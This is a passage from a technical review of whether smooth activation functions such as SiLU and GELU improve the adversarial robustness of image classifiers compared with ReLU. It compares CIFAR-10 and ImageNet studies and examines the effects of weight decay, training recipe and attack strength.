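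Batch normalisation rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. In a Wide ResNet, the activation function comes directly afterwards. If we ignore the shift, its input is γz, where z is the normalised value.

Shrinking γ only rescales a ReLU's output, which the next layer's weights can cancel. For SiLU,

$$\text{SiLU}(\gamma z) = \gamma\,\big[z\,s(\gamma z)\big]$$

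Factoring out γ leaves another γ inside the sigmoid. The function in brackets is $x\,s(\beta x)$ with β = γ, so weight decay on γ flattens it.

The next table shows how strongly this affects each function. It gives the slope at z = −2 and z = 2, two standard deviations either side of the mean, for an ordinary γ and a small one.

| Function | Slopes at γ = 1 | Slopes at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
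| Softplus, α = 10 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| GELU | −0.09 and 1.09 | 0.34 and 0.66 |
| SiLU | −0.09 and 1.09 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| ELU, a = 1 | 0.14 and 1 | 0.82 and 1 |

At γ = 0.1, a SiLU unit's slope stays between 0.40 and 0.60 for nearly all its inputs, so the unit is close to linear. ELU is even closer to linear. ReLU doesn't change, and softplus with α = 10 changes little because its bend is narrow.

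The same reasoning explains why, in the earlier results of Pang and colleagues, ELU, CELU and tanh did much worse at the usual weight decay, while softplus with α = 10 did well without any adjustment. The first three are all close to the line y = x for small inputs. SELU fits this explanation less well because its slope is about 1.76 just left of zero and 1.05 just right of it, which leaves a shallow kink however small the inputs are.

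Exempting γ from weight decay allows the effective sharpness of the SiLU to be adjusted during training. Dai and colleagues achieved something similar by making α trainable, and Yu and colleagues by fixing it at 14. Huang and colleagues' search did not include those sharper functions, so it does not show whether Yu and colleagues' 3-point gain would remain over a ReLU network trained with its own best weight decay.

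Some recipes probably don't need the exemption. Gowal and colleagues describe a single global weight decay and mention no exemption, yet SiLU still outperformed ReLU.

### Ten alternatives under shared settings

The widest recent comparison, a 2025 study by Dang and colleagues, did not tune the training settings separately for each activation function. It reports 66 results, one for each combination of function, training attack and learning-rate rule, so none come from a separate search over weight decay. It ran softplus with α = 1, which gives a gentle curve.

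The learning-rate rule affected the ranking. Dang and colleagues recommend ReLU when the learning rate is constant and suggest TELU, $x\tanh(e^x)$, as a strong alternative when it varies. They recommend CELU for training with a strong PGD attack. They conclude that no other activation beat ReLU in both clean and robust accuracy, but they report elsewhere in the paper that CELU did when the training attack had many steps. This exception matters because the other studies usually use a ten-step attack.

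The study's smooth group includes SELU, whose slope jumps at zero, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of a continuous slope.

The tests weaken the comparison further because Dang and colleagues rely mainly on FGSM and add a little random noise to the test images to disrupt the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the noise can average over it when computing the gradient, but FGSM does not. Their best robust accuracy, 67.96%, is higher than the 65.88% of Gowal and colleagues, but they measured it on a ResNet-18 under a much weaker attack. They considered four attacks, which did not include AutoAttack.

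### Differences from ReLU on CIFAR-10

The table covers only CIFAR-10 and gives differences in robust accuracy in percentage points. The mixture of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used is labeled "close to AutoAttack".

| Study | Recipe | Smooth activation | Difference from ReLU | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18, PGD-10, shared weight decay | Softplus, α = 10 | +0.7 | PGD-10 |
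| | | GELU | −1.4 | PGD-10 |
| | ResNet-18, PGD-10, a tenth of ReLU's weight decay | ELU | −1.5 | PGD-10 |
| | ResNet-18, TRADES, shared weight decay | Softplus, α = 10 | +1.5 | AutoAttack |
| | Wide ResNets, PGD-10, shared weight decay | Softplus, α = 10 | +0.4 to +0.5 | AutoAttack |
| | Wide ResNets, TRADES, shared weight decay | Softplus, α = 10 | −0.2 to +0.1 | AutoAttack |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, PGD-10, shared weight decay | SiLU | +0.6 | Close to AutoAttack |
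| | | GELU | −0.1 | Close to AutoAttack |
| | The same with 500,000 extra images | SiLU | +1.1 | Close to AutoAttack |
| | | GELU | +1.0 | Close to AutoAttack |
| *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* | TRADES for 100 epochs, weight decay tuned for each function | SiLU, softplus, GELU | Below ReLU in most cases | Several, including AutoAttack |
| | TRADES for 400 epochs with weight averaging | SiLU | Above ReLU, size not given in the text | Several, including AutoAttack |
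| Dang and colleagues | ResNet-18, six shared settings, no separate tuning | Seven functions classed as smooth | Mixed | Mainly FGSM |

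## Later ImageNet comparisons

Smooth activation functions also helped in later ImageNet experiments, but the gains ranged from about 1 to 9 points. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) measured a 9.1-point gain from replacing ReLU with GELU in a ResNet-50, close to the original rise from 33.0% to 42.3% with SiLU. With the same replacement, Peng and colleagues measured a gain of 2.5 points, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 1.0. All of them used a perturbation limit of 4/255.

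### GELU in a ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how much information each patch should take from the others. Their transformer was DeiT-S, which uses GELU by default and has about 22 million weights, compared with 25 million in a ResNet-50.

They trained every network with PGD-1 for 100 epochs. For the ResNets, they used Xie and colleagues' learning-rate schedule. Two of the four authors, including Xie, also worked on *Smooth Adversarial Training*, so this is a repeat by an overlapping team.

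| Test | ResNet-50, ReLU | ResNet-50, GELU | GELU's lead | DeiT-S, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.77% | 67.38% | 0.6 | 66.50% |
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.3 | 43.95% |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.8 | 41.03% |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.8 | 40.34% |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.0 | 40.32% |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.1 | 35.50% |

GELU's lead over ReLU grows as the attack gets stronger. Increasing the attack from 5 to 100 steps lowers the ReLU network's accuracy by 6.4 points and the GELU network's by 3.7. This fits the view that ReLU's gradients weaken short attacks, and it means that a weak test understates the benefit of a smooth function. The original experiment used only PGD, which left its result in some doubt, but a gain of similar size also appears under AutoAttack.

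Bai and colleagues concluded from the tie in the last row that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks, but the tie depends on the training recipe. When they trained DeiT-S, which uses GELU, the way they trained the ResNets, with plain momentum SGD and no strong augmentation, its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%, about the same as that of the ReLU ResNet-50.

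### An independent test with a smaller gain

Peng and colleagues, none of whom were on Xie's team, trained their networks with Wong and colleagues' single-step method and a cyclic learning rate. They changed only the activation function in a ResNet-50 and tested each network with PGD-10 on the full ImageNet validation set. The limits in the column headings apply to the test attack.

| Function | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
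|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 42.81% | 30.59% | 12.62% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 45.05% | 33.12% | 14.80% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 46.21% | 34.07% | 14.68% |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 42.52% | 30.38% | 12.76% |
| PSiLU | 56.38% | 44.90% | 33.76% | 15.40% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 44.44% | 32.22% | 13.71% |

At 4/255, SiLU gains 3.5 points over ReLU and GELU gains 2.5. Peng and colleagues trained three networks for the ReLU baseline, tested each three times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so both gains are much larger than the noise. PReLU, which learns its slope for negative inputs but keeps the kink at zero, does no better than ReLU.

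Peng and colleagues recommend fixed smooth functions over learned ones. They are right about PSSiLU, which has two learned parameters, but PSiLU's robust accuracy is only 0.3 points below SiLU's at 4/255 and is 0.7 points higher at 8/255. PSiLU's clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower, which is a better reason to prefer SiLU.

The most informative comparison between the two papers is GELU's gain under PGD-10, which was 6.8 points in Bai and colleagues' experiment and 2.5 points in Peng and colleagues'. Both teams trained a ResNet-50 with a single-step attack, so neither the architecture nor the number of training attack steps accounts for the difference.

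My best guess is that training length is the cause. The ReLU baseline of Peng and colleagues has a clean accuracy 10.7 points below that of Bai and colleagues, which suggests much less thorough training. Under PGD-10, the better-trained ReLU network is 3.6 points more robust, and the better-trained GELU network is 7.9 points more robust. The larger gain for GELU could mean that smooth functions need longer to fit the data or, equally, that ReLU networks start to overfit sooner. Another possible cause is the treatment of batch normalisation. Peng and colleagues say that a correct implementation exempts its parameters from weight decay, which matters for smooth functions, but they do not test SiLU with and without this exemption.

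SiLU also helped after other changes to the network. Peng and colleagues modified the ResNet-50 in four steps and measured accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 after each:

| Change | Robust accuracy | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, ReLU | 30.59% | |
| Depth and width redistributed between stages | 33.87% | 3.3 |
| Gentler downsampling and more channels in the first layers | 34.90% | 1.0 |
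| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel | 36.43% | 1.5 |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 39.65% | 3.2 |

SiLU adds almost as much accuracy at the end of this sequence as it did to the unmodified network, so its effect does not overlap much with those of the other changes. It accounts for about a third of the total 9.1-point gain, roughly as much as rearranging layers and channels without enlarging the network. With standard adversarial training instead of the single-step method, the complete redesign raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. This 9.2-point gain comes from all four changes together, so it does not measure the benefit of smoothness alone.

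Peng and colleagues also tried removing activation functions. A ResNet-50 block has three ReLUs. With two, average robust accuracy fell to 29.0%, and with one, to 24.8%. Removing ReLUs removes kinks, so a theory that blamed kinks alone would predict an improvement. (It also removes nonlinearity, which the network needs, so the test counts only weakly against the theory.)

### Four ReLU baselines

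The size of GELU's gain depends as much on the ReLU network as on the GELU network. ReLU ResNet-50s from four teams, all trained for a limit of 4/255, have very different AutoAttack accuracies:

| ReLU ResNet-50 | Training attack | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | one step | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | three steps, from pre-trained weights | 59.46% | 31.60% |
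| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | three steps | 65.88% | 33.18% |
| Peng and colleagues | standard adversarial training | 63.87% | 34.96% |

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) retested the 2020 network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, using RobustBench's 5,000 validation images. With that many images, an accuracy near 33% has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

The range is 8.6 points, nearly as large as the gain Bai and colleagues measured. The best ReLU network is within 0.6 points of their GELU network. Their ReLU baseline is a fair control for their recipe, since everything else is equal, but it understates what a ReLU ResNet-50 can do.

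One reading is that a smooth activation substitutes for extra attack steps. A GELU network trained with a one-step attack can then match a ReLU network trained with a three-step attack, using half the training computation. This reading would also explain why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained with three steps, found gains of only 1.0 point for GELU and 1.8 points for SiLU.

But Xie and colleagues had tried a second attack step with ReLU and gained only 0.6 points. If extra steps repaired ReLU, that run should have shown a larger gain. The teams also used different schedules, augmentation and starting weights, and nobody has varied both the number of attack steps and the activation function in full-length ImageNet training while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Until someone does, I consider the number of steps a plausible part of the explanation, but the other differences in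 the recipe are at least as likely to be.

### Transformer recipes with GELU throughout

Bai and colleagues had swapped activation functions while keeping the training recipe fixed. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) kept networks that use GELU and changed the recipe. Their results don't directly compare GELU with ReLU, but they show how much robust accuracy can change while the activation function stays the same.

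Their main network was XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights. They started from the usual recipe for training transformers on unaltered images, which relies on heavy augmentation: blending pairs of images, pasting patches of one image into another, random distortions and random erasing. They then made three changes, measured here with AutoAttack on ImageNet:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack | Points added |
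|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Perturbation limit rises gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% | 0.7 |
| Light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% | 9.4 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 in place of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 3.0 |

Dropping the heavy augmentation from XCiT-S12's training improves its robustness slightly more than GELU improved that of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50. With the original recipe, XCiT-S12 was only 2.3 points more robust than their ReLU ResNet-50, even though XCiT-S12 uses GELU.

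The same changes raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%, putting the transformer ahead of the GELU ResNet-50 it had previously tied. They also raised ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network redesigned along transformer lines, from a complete collapse (0.08%) to 44.44%. PoolFormer-M12, a smaller network that replaces attention with simple averaging, gained only 0.6 points, and its training was too unstable to use the higher weight decay.

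### What pre-training, augmentation and attack steps contribute

Singh and colleagues argued, by contrast, that heavy augmentation works if adversarial training starts from a network already trained on unaltered images. They trained with a two-step attack that adjusts its step size automatically, the same kind of attack that AutoAttack uses. They used GELU as the activation function in every network they trained.

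| Training, cumulative | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Start from weights trained on unaltered images | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| 300 epochs in place of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% |

(ViT-S is a small vision transformer with the same architecture as DeiT-S. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies.)

Pre-training, heavy augmentation and longer training together add 11.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 12.2 for ViT-S. Heavy augmentation adds 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T but nothing for ViT-S, which benefits most from pre-training and longer training. The first layer of both networks cuts the image into separate patches. Replacing it with a short stack of overlapping convolutions adds a further 0.9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 for ViT-S.

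Weight averaging had little or no effect here, although it improved robustness more than SiLU did in Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments without extra images. Label smoothing also made almost no difference.

Singh and colleagues write that varying weight decay around their default of 0.05 does not affect robustness. Lowering it to 0.005 changed almost nothing, but raising it to 0.5, the value Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, cut robustness from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T with the new first layers and from 44.0% to 37.2% for the corresponding ViT-S. Each team's recommendation works only with the rest of its own recipe, since strong weight decay and heavy augmentation both regularise the network. An activation function tested in one of these recipes could rank differently in the other.

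More attack steps brought small gains:

| Network, all with the new first layers | Epochs | Steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 1 | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 2 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 3 | 50.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B (about 89 million weights) | 250 | 2 | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 56.3% |

One step is nearly enough in a network with GELU and a good training recipe. The gradient explanation predicts this for a smooth network, but without a ReLU version of ConvNeXt, we cannot tell whether ReLU would need more steps.

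Even with GELU, training with one attack step may not be enough. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their largest transformer, XCiT-L12, with one step and got 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 45.24% of the smaller XCiT-M12. Training with two steps raised it to 47.60%. The one-step XCiT-L12 had scored higher than XCiT-M12 under PGD-10, a weaker attack, so testing with PGD-10 alone would not have revealed the problem.

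### How strong a short attack is when every network has GELU

Debenedetti and colleagues also measured how close a short attack comes to the worst perturbation. For an attack with k steps they computed

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_O)}{L(x+\delta_O)}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation found in k steps and $\delta_O$ is the one found by PGD-200, which they treat as the best available. If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then $d_1$ is −0.1. Values nearer zero mean that the short attack loses less.

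They calculated this on all 50,000 validation images over the course of training. Single-step attacks were more effective against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt trained with the light recipe than against a GELU ResNet-50. The attacks were least effective against XCiT-S12 with the same activation function when it was trained with heavy augmentation.

This result bears on Xie and colleagues' explanation that smooth functions help training find harder examples. Debenedetti and colleagues accept the idea that an easier inner step leads to a more robust network, and their ranking of networks supports it. But every network they compared used GELU, so the differences in attack strength came from the architecture and the recipe. Smoothness is at most one influence on how well a short attack works, and in this comparison the recipe could make a smooth network very hard to attack in a few steps.

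The weak attacks may also be a result of poor training rather than its cause, since a network that trains badly for some other reason may develop a loss surface on which short attacks fail.

### GELU in the strongest models

By 2023 GELU was standard at the top of the ImageNet rankings. Singh and colleagues compared 36 models under AutoAttack at 4/255. A ConvNeXt-B with their new first layers, trained with a three-step attack, had the highest robust accuracy, 56.28%. A Swin-B transformer followed at 56.16%, and the same ConvNeXt-B trained with a two-step attack reached 56.14%. Both architectures use GELU. On RobustBench, Wide ResNets have dominated the CIFAR leaderboards, while transformer-based models have led on ImageNet.

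This is weak evidence about activation functions, because the architectures already used GELU. It came to image transformers from language transformers, and ConvNeXt's designers adopted it from transformers along with many other design choices. The designers of these networks chose it for accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness researchers then adopted the networks because they were accurate and trained weights were available.

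GELU networks also cover nearly the full range of results. The ones that Singh and colleagues trained run from 31.7% to 56.3%, and the low end is below the best ReLU ResNet-50. Peng and colleagues put many architectures through the same single-step recipe they had used for ResNets, and under PGD-10 at 4/255 the GELU networks came out far behind:

| Network | Activation | Weights | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
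| ConvNeXt-T | GELU | 29 million | 10.51% |
| Swin-T | GELU | 28 million | 18.49% |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 26 million | 30.43% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | SiLU | 30 million | 33.26% |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | ReLU | 19 million | 34.82% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results of the GELU networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, to an optimiser, learning rate and augmentation that do not suit them, so this table does not show that GELU harms robustness. Similarly, when GELU networks win under recipes made for them, their success may be due to the recipe rather than GELU.

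The case for smooth functions is less settled than citations have made it look. Gowal and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both got mixed results, but Singh and colleagues cite them as having later confirmed the ImageNet benefit on CIFAR-10.

Recent work has done little to settle the ImageNet question. Yu and colleagues (2025, 2026) and Dang and colleagues (2025) studied activations in models adversarially trained on CIFAR images. The newest of the ImageNet measurements, by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), also uses the strongest combination of training attack and test.

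A proper comparison of activation functions in the leading models would require training a ConvNeXt or a Swin Transformer once with ReLU and once with GELU, and tuning the recipe for each. Swapping the function in a trained network is not enough, because the weights have adapted to the original function. The ReLU version would need its own pre-training on unaltered images before adversarial training, so comparing the two versions of a ConvNeXt-B would mean running both stages twice.
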